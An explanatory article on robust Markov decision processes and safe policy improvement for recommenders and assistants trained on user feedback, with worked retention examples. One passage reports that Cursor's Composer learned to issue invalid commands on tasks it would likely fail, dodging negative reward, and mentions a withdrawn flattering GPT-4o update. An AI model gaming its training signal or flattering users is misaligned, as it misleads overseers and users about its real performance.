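# Robust policies and safe fallbacks for deployed systems that learn from users

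## What can go wrong when a deployed system learns from its users?

Developers keep adjusting recommendation feeds, chatbots and coding assistants after release. Much of the adjustment is based on user behaviour, such as what people click on, how long they watch and whether they come back the next week. The usual framework is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Such a system acts on a model of how people will respond, and the model is never quite right. A change that looks good on last month's data can turn out badly with live users and be slow to undo. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) point out in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* that software running on many separate devices is hard to patch quickly, and that in fields such as clinical testing the outcome may take years to appear.

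Researchers have developed two broad ways to limit the damage. A designer can choose the behaviour with the best worst-case result across the environments that are plausible given the data, or can keep a trusted older version and fall back on it wherever the new one is doubtful. Both approaches use the same mathematical description of the problem.

### Decisions over time

That description is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a set of lecture notes, defines an MDP by its states, its actions, a reward for each step, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, and a starting point. In a video app, the state might be a user's profile and recent history, the action a list of videos, and the reward the minutes watched. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current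 state and action, so earlier events matter only if the state records them.

A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, the action to take or the probabilities of the possible actions. The policy now in use is the baseline policy, against which any replacement is compared. A policy's return is the total reward it collects over time, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count less. Because outcomes are uncertain, planners compare expected returns, also called values.

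In a small example, an engaged user of a service yields a reward each week and then either stays for another week or leaves for good. The discount factor is 0.95. The current policy earns 1 a week and keeps the user with probability 0.95. A new policy, perhaps a pushier feed, earns 1.2 a week and keeps the user with an estimated probability of 0.94.

Write r for the weekly reward, p for the staying probability and V for the value of an engaged user. This week's reward is certain. With probability p the user is still there next week, and the situation is then exactly what it is now, one week later and so discounted once. A user who has left yields nothing. Therefore

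V = r + 0.95pV, which gives V = r/(1 − 0.95p).

Adding up the weekly rewards gives the same value. The user is still engaged after t weeks with probability p^t, so the value is r(1 + 0.95p + (0.95p)² + …) = r/(1 − 0.95p). The current policy is worth 1/(1 − 0.9025) = 10.26, and the new one 1.2/(1 − 0.893) = 11.21. A planner that trusts the estimate switches, for a gain of about 9%. Keeping the old policy for one more week and then using the new one forever is worth 1 + 0.9025 × 11.21 = 11.12, slightly less than switching now.

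The gain comes entirely from the new policy collecting rewards sooner. On average the current policy keeps a user for 20 weeks and the new one for under 17, and without discounting each would collect exactly 20 per user. At a discount factor of 0.95 a week, a reward one year away counts for only about 7% of its undiscounted value. One of Grand-Clément's exercises gives another interpretation of the discount factor, in which 1 − γ is the chance, at each step, that the whole process stops and yields no further reward. Here that could be a 5% weekly chance that the service shuts down, on top of the chance that the user leaves.

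The Chinese video platform Kuaishou runs a real system of this kind in its app, described by Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*. The system's action is a set of weights on eight predicted reactions, such as watch time, likes and follows, and the app then shows the six videos with the highest weighted scores. The policy is trained to shorten the time until the user next opens the app, with a discount factor of 0.95 from one session to the next. In a live test against an older tuning method, people opened the app about 0.45% more often and next-day retention rose by 0.053%. Kuaishou treats even a 0.01% improvement in retention as significant. The example's gap of a whole percentage point is far larger, and few companies have enough users to measure effects as small as Kuaishou's.

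### Users as reward and as environment

User feedback has two roles in a system that learns from it, and either can fail without the other. *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025) models both in one Markov decision process, where users are the environment in which the recommender acts and their likes and dislikes are the reward it is trained to increase.

When a system uses feedback as a reward, the feedback stands in for something harder to observe. The first author of a study of X's feed told Stanford (2026) that platforms rank by engagement because it is easy to measure. The study covered 715 American users in the autumn of 2024. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies made up 6.8% of interactions but seemed to carry outsized weight in the ranking, so people who answered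 posts that angered them received more of the same. Angry and delighted replies both count as interest. The study was observational, and X's former head of product said publicly that the weighting has since changed.

Users sometimes don't know whether the system succeeded. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained small language models every night on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted. One judge was a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction. On a benchmark where simulated customers saw the conversation but not the database, this judge read the reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted for training were failures for which the customers had thanked the agent. A judge that read reactions more accurately would not have helped, because the customers' thanks carried no information about the outcome. Because the customers were simulated,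 the 80% figure does not estimate how often real people thank an agent for a failure.

A third kind of trouble starts in the plumbing between reaction and reward. The company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses as often as every five hours. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, recount, the training pipeline at first threw away any example in which the model issued an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since those examples never brought a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. (OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 is the best-known case of user approval misleading a product's training.)

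Users are also part of the environment that the policy acts on. The probabilities that someone stays, leaves, or loses patience are transition probabilities in the MDP, and somebody has to estimate them. Jackson and colleagues find it much easier to simulate the computer on which Composer runs commands than the person directing it, and they train on real users partly to avoid the errors of a simulated one. This removes the mismatch between simulated and real users for the version people are using now, but how they will respond to the next version still has to be predicted.

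### Three ways to get 0.94 wrong

The simplest problem is too little data. The standard estimate of a transition probability is the fraction of times a particular next state followed when the system took a given action in a given state. Suppose 500 users tried the new policy for a week and 470 stayed. The estimate is 0.94, with a standard error of about 0.011, so the true rate could plausibly be 0.92 or 0.96. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that any method that works from samples carries this risk. This kind of error is the most tractable because it shrinks at a known rate. With 50,000 users, the standard error falls to about 0.001. In a realistic MDP, though, the data are spread over many combinations of state and action, and the rare ones may have only a handful of observations each.

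More data will not repair a wrongly specified model. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) describes the case where no model in the class matches the true dynamics in every state, so the learner cannot arrive at a perfectly accurate one however long it trains. The formula r/(1 − 0.95p) assumes the same staying probability for everybody. *Customer-Base Valuation in a Contractual Setting* (Fader and Hardie, 2010) shows how large an error that assumption can cause, using a hypothetical firm whose customers each bring in $100 a year. With a single retention rate of 0.691 and a 10% discount rate, the textbook calculation values the customer base at $4.9 million. But a third of each year's new customers renew with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.5. The less loyal customers tend to leave first, so the retention rate of each year's cohort climbs from 0.633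 at the first renewal to 0.798 at the fourth. The correct value is $7.9 million, so the single-rate calculation is 38% too low.

The same thing can reverse the decision in the user-retention example. Suppose that under the current policy half of new users stay with probability 0.99 and half with 0.91, while under the new policy everyone stays with probability 0.94. The average first-week rates are still 0.95 and 0.94, so the planner's estimates are right. But the current policy is now worth 12.09 per new user, because its loyal half stays for a very long time, and the new one is still worth 11.21. Switching is therefore a mistake, and a one-week trial would not reveal it, however many users it included.

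Users also change, both for reasons unrelated to the policy and because of it. Cai and colleagues report that retention differs between weekdays and weekends and that outside events disturb it, so the results of a trial in a holiday week may not apply to other weeks. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised their engagement and shifted their political opinions towards more conservative positions, so by the end the algorithmic feed was serving a somewhat different population from the one it had started with.

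Users also change their behaviour on purpose. In the online experiment of *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), participants did so when they believed it would bring them better recommendations. A change caused by the deployed policy itself is called a performative effect. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models this by making the transition probabilities and rewards depend on the policy, so that each policy has its own environment. Data gathered under the old policy therefore come from that policy's environment, not the new one's. Even a careful trial on a few users can miss reactions that appear only once everyone has the new feed and has learned how it works.

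A protection against one kind of error may not protect against another. A margin of error computed from the sample size covers only sampling error. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) allows for error from limited samples "and other modeling issues", and lets the designer set the margin from either statistics or domain knowledge. Only a margin set from domain knowledge could cover a wrong model or a shifting population, and the guarantee would then be only as reliable as the designer's judgement.

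### What "safe" promises

Laroche and colleagues call safety in reinforcement learning "an overloaded term". It can concern errors in the estimated model, the randomness of outcomes even under a correct model, the ability of operators to interrupt the system, or the hazards of trying actions in a dangerous environment. In work on replacing one policy with another, it usually has the narrow meaning that Petrik and colleagues give it, where a policy is safe if its true return is no worse than the baseline's.

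Since nobody can be certain of the true return, the working version adds two allowances. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

Pr(return of new policy ≥ return of baseline − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ζ is the shortfall the designer will tolerate and δ the tolerated chance of doing worse than that. This is safe policy improvement, although with a positive ζ it doesn't strictly require any improvement. In the example, with ζ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, a method that meets the standard must deliver a policy worth at least 9.76 per user with probability 95%.

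A policy guaranteed to be no worse than the baseline can still be harmful. Galesloot and colleagues point out that this guarantee, used in their own field, assumes the baseline is safe and doesn't ensure any minimum level of safety in the result. The baseline may well be doing harm already. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political tweets it selected for them. If that ranking were the baseline and engagement were the reward, a new policy could be just as divisive and still count as safe.

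Galesloot and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by assuming that someone has already listed the states to avoid, which is easier to do for a robot near a ledge than for a news feed. The weaker guarantee is still useful. It gives a product manager a definite requirement to set before releasing an untested policy, and it rules out the case where months of learning leave users worse off by the company's own measure.

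### Trusting the estimate

The planner in the example does not meet even the weaker standard. It treats the estimated model as accurate and picks the best policy in it, which Petrik and colleagues call solving the simulator. They prove that the resulting policy's return falls short of the true optimum by at most 2γR/(1 − γ)² times the largest error in the estimated probabilities, where R is the largest possible reward per step. With γ = 0.95 and R = 1.2, the multiplier is 912. If the staying probability is off by one percentage point, the leaving probability is too, so the error is 0.02 and the bound allows a loss of about 18, which is more than the total return of either policy. The real loss would be far smaller, but a bound this loose cannot show that switching is better than leaving things alone.

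Grand-Clément raises the same doubt without the bound. The value of a policy can depend on the transition probabilities in complicated ways, so a policy that does well under the estimated probabilities may do badly under others close to them. The planner switched after comparing 11.21 with 10.26, but that comparison depends on a staying probability of 0.94 that nobody has observed directly, so the switch may have been a mistake if 0.94 is wrong.

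## How is a policy chosen for the worst plausible environment?

A planner who picks the policy with the highest estimated return should expect some disappointment, even if the estimates are right on average, because the top-ranked policy is more likely than the others to have been overestimated. This is known as the optimizer's curse. Ou and Bi (2024) point out in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that it does more damage in a sequential problem, because the planner acts on the mistaken belief for the whole planning period.

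A robust planner considers every model that is plausible given the data, called the uncertainty set, instead of a single estimate. It works out how badly each policy could do under the models in that set and picks the policy whose worst result is best.

### A game against an adversary

In symbols, a robust policy solves

max over π of [ min over P in U of R(π, P) ],

where π is a policy, P is a full set of transition probabilities, U is the uncertainty set and R is the expected discounted return. A simple choice of U lets each estimated probability be wrong by at most some ε, with a smaller ε where there are more observations.

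Researchers often describe this formula as a game. The planner first announces a policy, and then an imaginary opponent, called the adversary or "nature", picks the model in U under which that policy does worst. The adversary is only a way to picture the minimum, and using it doesn't require believing that users want to harm the company. The policy may react to everything that has happened so far, but the adversary must keep the model it picked at the start. Models that change over time need a separate treatment.

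If the true model is in U, the policy's true return cannot be lower than its worst-case return. So if the planner builds U by a method that captures the true model 95% of the time, the worst-case return is a valid lower bound on the true return at least 95% of the time. Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* includes this result as an exercise. The next section covers how large U must be to capture the true model that often.

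The guarantee covers only the reward that the system records, so it doesn't help when clicks poorly reflect what users want. A planner can also treat the rewards as uncertain. Grand-Clément finds that case somewhat easier, because the return is a weighted sum of the rewards but depends on the transition probabilities in a much more complicated way.

Satia and Lave studied planning with imprecisely known probabilities in 1973. The modern form dates from 2005, when Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui built uncertainty sets from statistical measures of distance and extended the standard step-by-step planning algorithm to them. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) widened the class of workable sets and proved that the problem is computationally hard if the sets are unrestricted. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik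 and Wiesemann, 2026) reports applications including hospital operations, energy systems and plans to disrupt nuclear weapons projects.

### Why the general problem is hard

For an arbitrary uncertainty set, even finding the worst model for a fixed policy is NP-hard. This means that a fast general method for it would also solve a huge family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

Grand-Clément gives a proof, adapted from Goh and coauthors, that uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a standard NP-hard problem. The problem is to decide whether, on a map of n towns joined by one-way roads, some route visits every town exactly once and ends where it began. In the proof, the towns are states, and the traveller collects a reward of 1 at the starting town and nothing elsewhere. The traveller has no actions to choose, and the adversary sets the probability of taking each road. The probabilities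 on the roads out of each town must add up to 1, as usual, but here the probabilities on the roads into each town must too.

The adversary tries to bring the traveller back to the start as rarely as possible. Under the extra rule, the average time between visits cannot exceed n steps, so the return cannot fall below 1/(1 − γ^n). It equals this bound only if the traveller comes back after exactly n steps every time, which requires a complete tour. Anyone who could compute the worst-case return could therefore tell whether a tour exists.

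The extra rule makes this difficult. Sending more traffic from Town A to Town C leaves less room for traffic from Town B to Town C, so the adversary cannot choose the traffic from each town separately.

A general uncertainty set can also mean that no best policy depends only on the current state, whereas an ordinary MDP always has one that does. Grand-Clément gives a small example. Every second step, the planner chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, and both states then lead back to the start. The planner doesn't know which action is which, and U contains just the two possibilities.

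With a discount factor of 0.95, a policy without memory can do no better than toss a coin at every step, which gives it a value of 4.87. A policy with memory tosses the coin once, observes the resulting state, and from then on always takes the action that leads to the good state. Its value is 9.27 whichever model is true. In larger problems, a policy that needs the full history may be very hard to store and deploy.

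The advantage of memory disappears if U also includes every mixture of the two models. The adversary can then pick the model in which each action leads to the good state half the time, which leaves nothing to learn. A set that contains all mixtures of its members is convex, and several results below require convexity.

### One state at a time

The usual remedy is to assume rectangularity, which means that the adversary can choose the worst case separately for each state, or for each state and action. The uncertainty set is called rectangular because any plausible transition probabilities for one state can be combined with any plausible ones for another, just as any x-coordinate in a rectangle can be combined with any y-coordinate. A designer can test a set by taking two models from it and combining some states' probabilities from the first with the remaining states' probabilities from the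 second. If every such combination is also in the set, the set is rectangular by state.

Rectangular sets have two common forms. A state-rectangular (s-rectangular) set has a separate collection of plausible probabilities for each state, covering all the actions in that state together. A state-action-rectangular (sa-rectangular) set has a separate collection for each action in each state. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

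Rectangularity helps because it lets the adversary choose the transition probabilities in each state independently of those in other states, just as the planner chooses actions. When the policy is fixed, the adversary then faces an ordinary MDP. Its actions in each state are the transition probabilities allowed there, and its rewards are the planner's with the sign reversed. Standard algorithms can solve this MDP to find the worst model.

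Using a state-rectangular set can make the planner too pessimistic. Suppose an app has new users and regulars, and a feed of short clips would please one group and bore the other, but nobody knows which. A state-rectangular set that contains both plausible models must also contain a model in which the feed bores everyone, so the planner guards against a case that the evidence has ruled out. Ou and Bi note that the rectangularity assumption often fails in practice.

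Dropping the rectangularity assumption is difficult. Grand-Clément proves that step-by-step calculation can give the right answer for every reward function, starting point and discount factor only if the uncertainty set is state-rectangular once all mixtures of its members are included. Some other sets work when the rewards have a restricted form. Ho and colleagues mention one kind of set in which a few underlying factors determine all the transition probabilities, which sounds closer to how a user population varies.

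### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary MDP, the value of a state is the best available sum of this step's reward and the discounted value of whatever comes next. This is the Bellman equation, and V = r + 0.95pV in the retention example was a simple case of it. The robust version adds a minimum. For a state-action-rectangular set it reads

v(s) = max over a of [ min over p in U(s,a) of Σ p(s′)·(r(s,a,s′) + γv(s′)) ],

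where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and U(s,a) holds the plausible next-state probabilities after action a in state s. For each action the adversary picks the worst probabilities, and the planner then takes the action whose worst case is best.

The unknown v appears on both sides, so the planner solves the equation by repetition. The algorithm is robust value iteration:

1. Start with any guess for the values, such as zero everywhere.
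2. For each state and action, find the probabilities in U(s,a) that give the lowest expected sum of reward and discounted next value.
3. Set each state's new value to the highest of these worst cases.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no value changes by more than ε(1 − γ) in a round.

The values are then within ε of the solution. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, as in ordinary value iteration. The planner's policy is to take the action chosen in step 3 for each state. Small errors in the values can cause larger losses in the policy. The policy's shortfall is at most 2εγ/(1 − γ), or 38ε at a discount factor of 0.95, so a planner who wants a policy within 0.1 of the best should compute the values to within about 0.0026.

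### The worst case inside an L1 ball

Step 2 contains a small optimisation problem, whose difficulty depends on the shape of U(s,a). The easiest shape to work with by hand is the L1 ball, which contains every probability distribution within L1 distance κ, the radius, of the estimate. The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries.

The adversary wants to lower the expected value of the next state. The cheapest way is to take probability from the best next state and give it to the worst. Moving an amount m lowers one entry by m and raises another by m, so it uses up 2m of the radius, and the adversary can move κ/2 in total. The expected next value falls by

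(κ/2) × (value of best next state − value of worst next state).

In the retention example, the new policy's estimated probabilities of staying and leaving were (0.94, 0.06). A radius of 0.20 lets the adversary move 0.10 of probability from staying to leaving, which gives (0.84, 0.16). The new policy's worst-case value is therefore 1.2/(1 − 0.95 × 0.84) = 5.94, down from 11.21.

Suppose the company knows the staying probability of 0.95 almost exactly, because it has run the current policy for years. That policy then keeps its value of 10.26, and the robust choice is to stay with it, whereas the ordinary planner chose to switch.

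Robust value iteration reaches the same decision by an instructive route. Starting from zero, each round adds one week to the planning horizon:

| Weeks planned for | Current policy this week | New policy this week | Better worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 | New |
| 2 | 2.08 | 2.16 | New |
| 3 | 2.95 | 2.92 | Current |
| 4 | 3.66 | 3.55 | Current |

Over one or two weeks, the extra reward of 0.2 outweighs the risk of losing the user, but from three weeks onwards the current policy is always better. After 68 rounds, the value is within 0.01 of 10.26.

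A radius of 0.20 is very cautious for a trial of 500 users with a standard error of about 0.011. A much smaller radius would lead to the same decision, because the new policy falls behind once its staying probability drops below 0.9295, and a radius of 0.021 is enough to allow that.

The assumption about the current policy matters more. If the planner gave that policy the same radius of 0.20, its staying probability could fall to 0.85 and its worst-case value to 5.19. The planner would then choose the new policy, which has a worst-case value of 5.94. Robust planning compares worst cases and gives no special weight to the policy already in use, so it protects that policy only when the data about it are better.

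With more than two next states, the best one may have less probability than the radius allows the adversary to move. The adversary then takes the rest from the next-best state. Suppose that next week a user will be heavy (worth 12) with probability 0.05, light (worth 10) with probability 0.80, or gone (worth 0) with probability 0.15, and that the adversary can move 0.10. It moves 0.05 from "heavy" and 0.05 from "light" to "gone". The probabilities become (0, 0.75, 0.25), and the expected next value falls from 8.6 to 7.5.

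*Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) uses the simple formula in all cases. In this example, the formula gives 7.4, which corresponds to a probability of −0.05 for "heavy". The researchers accept that their sets may contain "absurd models" and lead to needlessly conservative policies, because the formula lets a program compute the worst case without a search.

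The value of the game is the same whether the planner or the adversary moves first, if the set of models is closed and state-action-rectangular, or closed, convex and state-rectangular. The robust policy is therefore also an ordinary best policy for one pessimistic model in the set. In the retention example, that model has staying probabilities of 0.95 for the current policy and 0.84 for the new one. Someone who has to defend a robust decision can show colleagues that model and ask whether they find it believable.

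### When it pays to toss a coin

The two forms of rectangularity differ in what the adversary knows when it chooses the transition probabilities. Under the state-action form, as Ou and Bi explain, it can in effect see the planner's action first. Under the state-only form, it must choose probabilities for every action in the state before it sees which one the policy takes, so the planner can benefit from choosing its actions at random.

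Suppose a company is choosing between two untested feeds, A and B. Each earns 1.2 a week and has an estimated staying probability of 0.94. This example ignores the current policy. Suppose also that the errors in the two estimates share a single L1 budget of 0.20, so the adversary can lower the two staying probabilities by a total of 0.10, in any split. The resulting uncertainty set is rectangular by state but not by action.

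If the policy always shows the same feed, whether A or B, the adversary uses its whole budget on that feed and the staying probability falls to 0.84. If a coin toss picks the feed each week, the part of the budget used on either feed takes effect only half the time, so the average staying probability is 0.89 however the adversary splits the budget. The worst-case value rises from 5.94 to 1.2/(1 − 0.95 × 0.89) = 7.77.

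Under the state-action form, with a separate radius of 0.20 for each feed, the coin would achieve nothing. The adversary could push both feeds down to 0.84 at once. That is why sets of this form always have a best policy that doesn't randomise, while for state-only sets every best policy may have to. The robust Bellman equation changes accordingly. The planner now chooses a probability π(a) for each action, and the adversary chooses for all the actions together:

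v(s) = max over π of [ min over P in U(s) of Σ π(a)·P(s′|s,a)·(r(s,a,s′) + γv(s′)) ],

with the sum now over both actions and next states. For a closed convex set, a policy that looks only at the current state is still good enough.

The right form for a product depends on how its estimates could go wrong. A shared budget reflects the belief that the estimates for all the actions are unlikely to be at their worst together. Ho and colleagues say that the state-only form typically produces policies that perform better, for example when the planner estimates the set from data. Randomising has a practical drawback in fields such as medicine, where Grand-Clément says it may be hard to explain to practitioners why a random number generator picked the treatment. This matters less for a news feed, because online services routinely randomise what users see.

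### Other shapes of uncertainty set

The L1 ball is one of several ways to define which distributions are close to the estimate. With only two possible next states, the choice hardly matters, because every sensible set is an interval of staying probabilities. For example, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the gap between a distribution p and the estimate q as Σ p·log(p/q). The KL divergence of (0.84, 0.16) from (0.94, 0.06) is about 0.062, so a KL set with that radius gives the new policy the same worst case of 5.94.

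With more next states, the shapes behave differently. In an L1 ball, the adversary moves probability from the best outcomes to the worst one. In a KL set, it makes every outcome more or less likely according to its value. The KL divergence is infinite if p gives any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under q. A KL set around raw frequencies therefore excludes any outcome that never occurred in the data, while an L1 ball allows it. If no user in a small trial deleted their account, a KL set treats deletion as impossible, which a designer may not want to assume.

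The Wasserstein distance also counts how far probability moves between states. The designer sets the distance between each pair of states, so turning a daily user into one who visits every other day can count as a much smaller change than losing that user. L1 and KL don't depend on how similar states are. Wasserstein sets are therefore attractive when the states have a natural geometry, but the result is only as sensible as the distances the designer supplies. Grand-Clément shows that "distributionally robust" MDPs, which put the uncertainty on a probability distribution over models, reduce to robust MDPs, and illustrates this with Wasserstein sets.

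### Faster algorithms

Robust value iteration needs about as many rounds as ordinary value iteration, but each round takes more computation because the program must solve the adversary's problem for every state. State-only sets take longer because the program has to find the planner's mixture of actions and the adversary's response together. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem used commercial optimisation software for this problem, an approach that Ho and colleagues consider suitable mainly for small problems.

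Ho and colleagues (2026) test guesses to find the lowest value the adversary can force. Their method applies to sets in which all the actions in a state share one budget, as feeds A and B did. For each action separately, it finds the smallest change to the estimated probabilities that brings that action's value down to the guess. It then adds up the sizes of these changes and compares the total with the budget. If the total is within the budget, the lowest value is at or below the guess, and otherwise it is above. Repeatedly halving the range of possible values then finds the answer quickly.

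In the two-feed example, the adversary must move 0.05 of probability in each feed to lower both staying probabilities to 0.89. Each change has an L1 distance of 0.10, so the total is 0.20, which is exactly the budget. The answer is therefore 0.89, the same as with the coin toss, and the method reaches it without evaluating any mixture of actions.

This helps because each cost calculation involves a single action and has a simple structure. For S states and A actions, Ho and colleagues derive the following amounts of computation for one round over all states. The last column assumes 1,000 states and 10 actions and ignores constants, so it allows only a rough comparison.

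| Type of update | Growth in cost per round | 1,000 states, 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | AS² | 10 million |
| Robust, KL set | AS² log A | 23 million |
| Robust, weighted L1 set | AS² log S | 69 million |
| Robust, weighted L2 set | AS³ | 10 billion |
| Robust, general-purpose solver | A³S³ | 1 trillion |

L2 sets use ordinary straight-line distance, and the bounds leave out a factor that depends on the accuracy required. For L1 sets, the best earlier bound was AS³ log S, and the new method's bound is lower by a factor of S, the number of states. In the paper's experiments on synthetic problems and standard benchmarks, the new algorithms ran several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers.

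Earlier methods achieved some of this speed by using looser sets. The formula that Kumar and colleagues use removes the search for the worst model. They built it into policy gradient training, which improves a policy by many small adjustments and is the standard way to train large reinforcement learning systems. One robust update then takes about as long as an ordinary one, and in their experiments it was about 100 times faster than the best previous robust updates. The 2026 methods keep every probability at zero or above and are still nearly as fast as ordinary planning for L1 and KL sets. For problems with a manageable number of states, computing time is no longer a strong reason to avoid robust planning.

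### States that cannot be listed

A real recommender has too many possible states to list. A user's profile and history may amount to hundreds of numbers, and no two users are ever in quite the same state. Ordinary reinforcement learning handles this by fitting a function, such as a neural network, that predicts the value of any state from those numbers.

Combining such a function with a robust update can make the values diverge, even when the function is linear. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*. The robust update shrinks the largest error over all states, but fitting the function afterwards minimises an average squared error. That fit can increase the largest error by at least as much as the update reduced it.

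Earlier work restored convergence by limiting the adversary. One condition is that no model in the set gives any next state more than 1/γ times its probability under a reference model, which allows an increase of about 5% when the discount factor γ is 0.95. In the retention example, the adversary could then raise the probability of leaving from 0.06 to only 0.063, compared with 0.16 under the L1 ball of radius 0.20. Later proposals also need very small sets when the discount factor is close to 1. These conditions exclude from the set much of the error that a planner would want to guard against.

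Li and colleagues restrict the shape of the set instead of its size. The designer supplies a finite number of complete models, and in each state the adversary may choose any weighted mixture of them. In one of their examples, stock control across a supply chain, the models could describe low, normal and peak demand. For a feed, they might be several user simulators, each fitted to a different period or group of users. The adversary has only a few weights to choose in each state, however complicated the states are.

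Their algorithm alternates between estimating how well the current policy performs under the worst mixture, using transitions simulated from the supplied models, and improving the policy. They prove that the number of samples needed to get within ε of the best policy grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many samples. No method can beat that rate even for ordinary MDPs, so robustness leaves the rate unchanged, apart from logarithmic factors. Memory and computation do not depend on the number of states, and the method places no special limit on the discount factor or the size of the set.

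These theoretical bounds hold only up to the error of the fitted function. If that function cannot represent the true values well, more samples will not remove the error. The set is also limited to the simulators the designer supplied and mixtures of them. If every simulator assumes that bored users leave gradually, no mixture will include a sudden mass departure, and the policy will have no protection against one.

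## How large should the set of plausible environments be?

The radius of 0.20 in the retention example was an arbitrary choice, but it decided how bad the new policy looked. It also decided how far anyone could rely on the result, because a policy's worst-case return over the uncertainty set U, written z below, is a guaranteed minimum only if the true environment lies in U. When the planner builds U from random data,

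Pr(true return ≥ z) ≥ Pr(true environment is in U),

so the planner has to make U large enough to capture the truth with the required probability.

### Too small or too large

Suppose the planner allows an error of only 0.01 in the new policy's staying probability, so that U runs from 0.93 to 0.95. The new policy's worst-case value is then 10.30, just above the current policy's 10.26, so the planner switches. But the 500-user trial could not rule out a true staying probability of 0.92. If that is the true value, the new policy is worth only 9.52, and the company has switched to a worse policy. The worst-case guarantee of 10.30 does not apply because 0.92 lies outside U.

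At the other extreme, U might include a model in which every user leaves after a week. The new policy's worst-case value is then 1.2, however well the trial went. A KL set becomes this pessimistic at a finite radius. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) gives this radius as log(1/p), where p is the smallest transition probability. Beyond it, the adversary can always pick the worst next state that is possible, so the estimated probabilities no longer affect the worst-case value. With a leaving probability of 0.06, the radius is 2.81.

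Excessive caution has drawbacks outside software too. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) gives the example of an electricity planner whose overly large set leads to unnecessary infrastructure, which customers pay for.

### How much data the decision needs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a set size that is valid whatever the true staying probability is. For n independent users, each of whom stays or leaves,

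Pr(|observed rate − true rate| ≥ h) ≤ 2·exp(−2nh²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for n gives n = log(40)/(2h²), or about 1.84/h². A half-width h of 0.10, which corresponds to the L1 radius of 0.20, requires about 185 users.

A trial of 500 users is far too small to justify switching to the new policy, which is better than the current one only if its staying probability exceeds 0.9295. With an estimate of 0.94, the trial gives a half-width of 0.061, so the staying probability could be as low as 0.879. The new policy's worst-case value is then 7.29, and a robust planner keeps the current policy. Switching would require a half-width below about 0.0105. This takes about 16,600 users, because the half-width shrinks with the square root of the number of users.

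Hoeffding's inequality requires so many users because it allows for the most variable case, a rate of 0.5. Outcomes vary much less when the rate is near 0.94. The usual normal approximation uses this lower variance, so it needs only about 2,000 users for the same half-width, although its 95% confidence level is approximate. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, suggest tightening such sets with Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance. The Hoeffding and normal calculations both cover only sampling error.

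With many states the numbers get much worse. For S states and A actions, Petrik and Russell give the radius of the Hoeffding set for each state and action as

√[(2/n) · log(S·A·2^S/δ)],

where n counts the observations of that state and action, and δ is the tolerated chance of failure. The factor S·A appears because all the sets must hold at once, so they have to share the tolerated 5%. The factor 2^S covers errors in every possible group of next states.

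With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a radius of 0.20 requires about 35,000 observations of every action in every state, or about 350 million in total. Almost all of these are needed because of the 2^S term. If the ranking of states from best to worst is already known, S can replace 2^S, and the number falls to about 960 observations of each action in each state. Few companies could confidently rank a thousand user states, but a rough order may be obvious.

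### Covering only what matters

Petrik and Russell argue that a confidence region protects against more than it needs to. It gives valid lower bounds for every policy at once, while the company will deploy only one. In the retention example, only an overestimate of the staying probability can cause a bad switch. A one-sided Hoeffding inequality is therefore enough, which reduces the number of users needed from 16,600 to about 13,500. With many states the reduction can be larger, because many more errors are harmless.

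Their method is Bayesian. The planner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible models, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. A simple Bayesian set is the smallest L1 ball that holds enough of the posterior probability. Their more refined algorithm, RSVF, first solves the robust problem to find which next states are valuable. It then builds a set that gives a safe estimate for those particular values, solves the problem again, and repeats until the estimate is safe for its own solution. The algorithm may never finish, in which case it can use the simple Bayesian sets instead.

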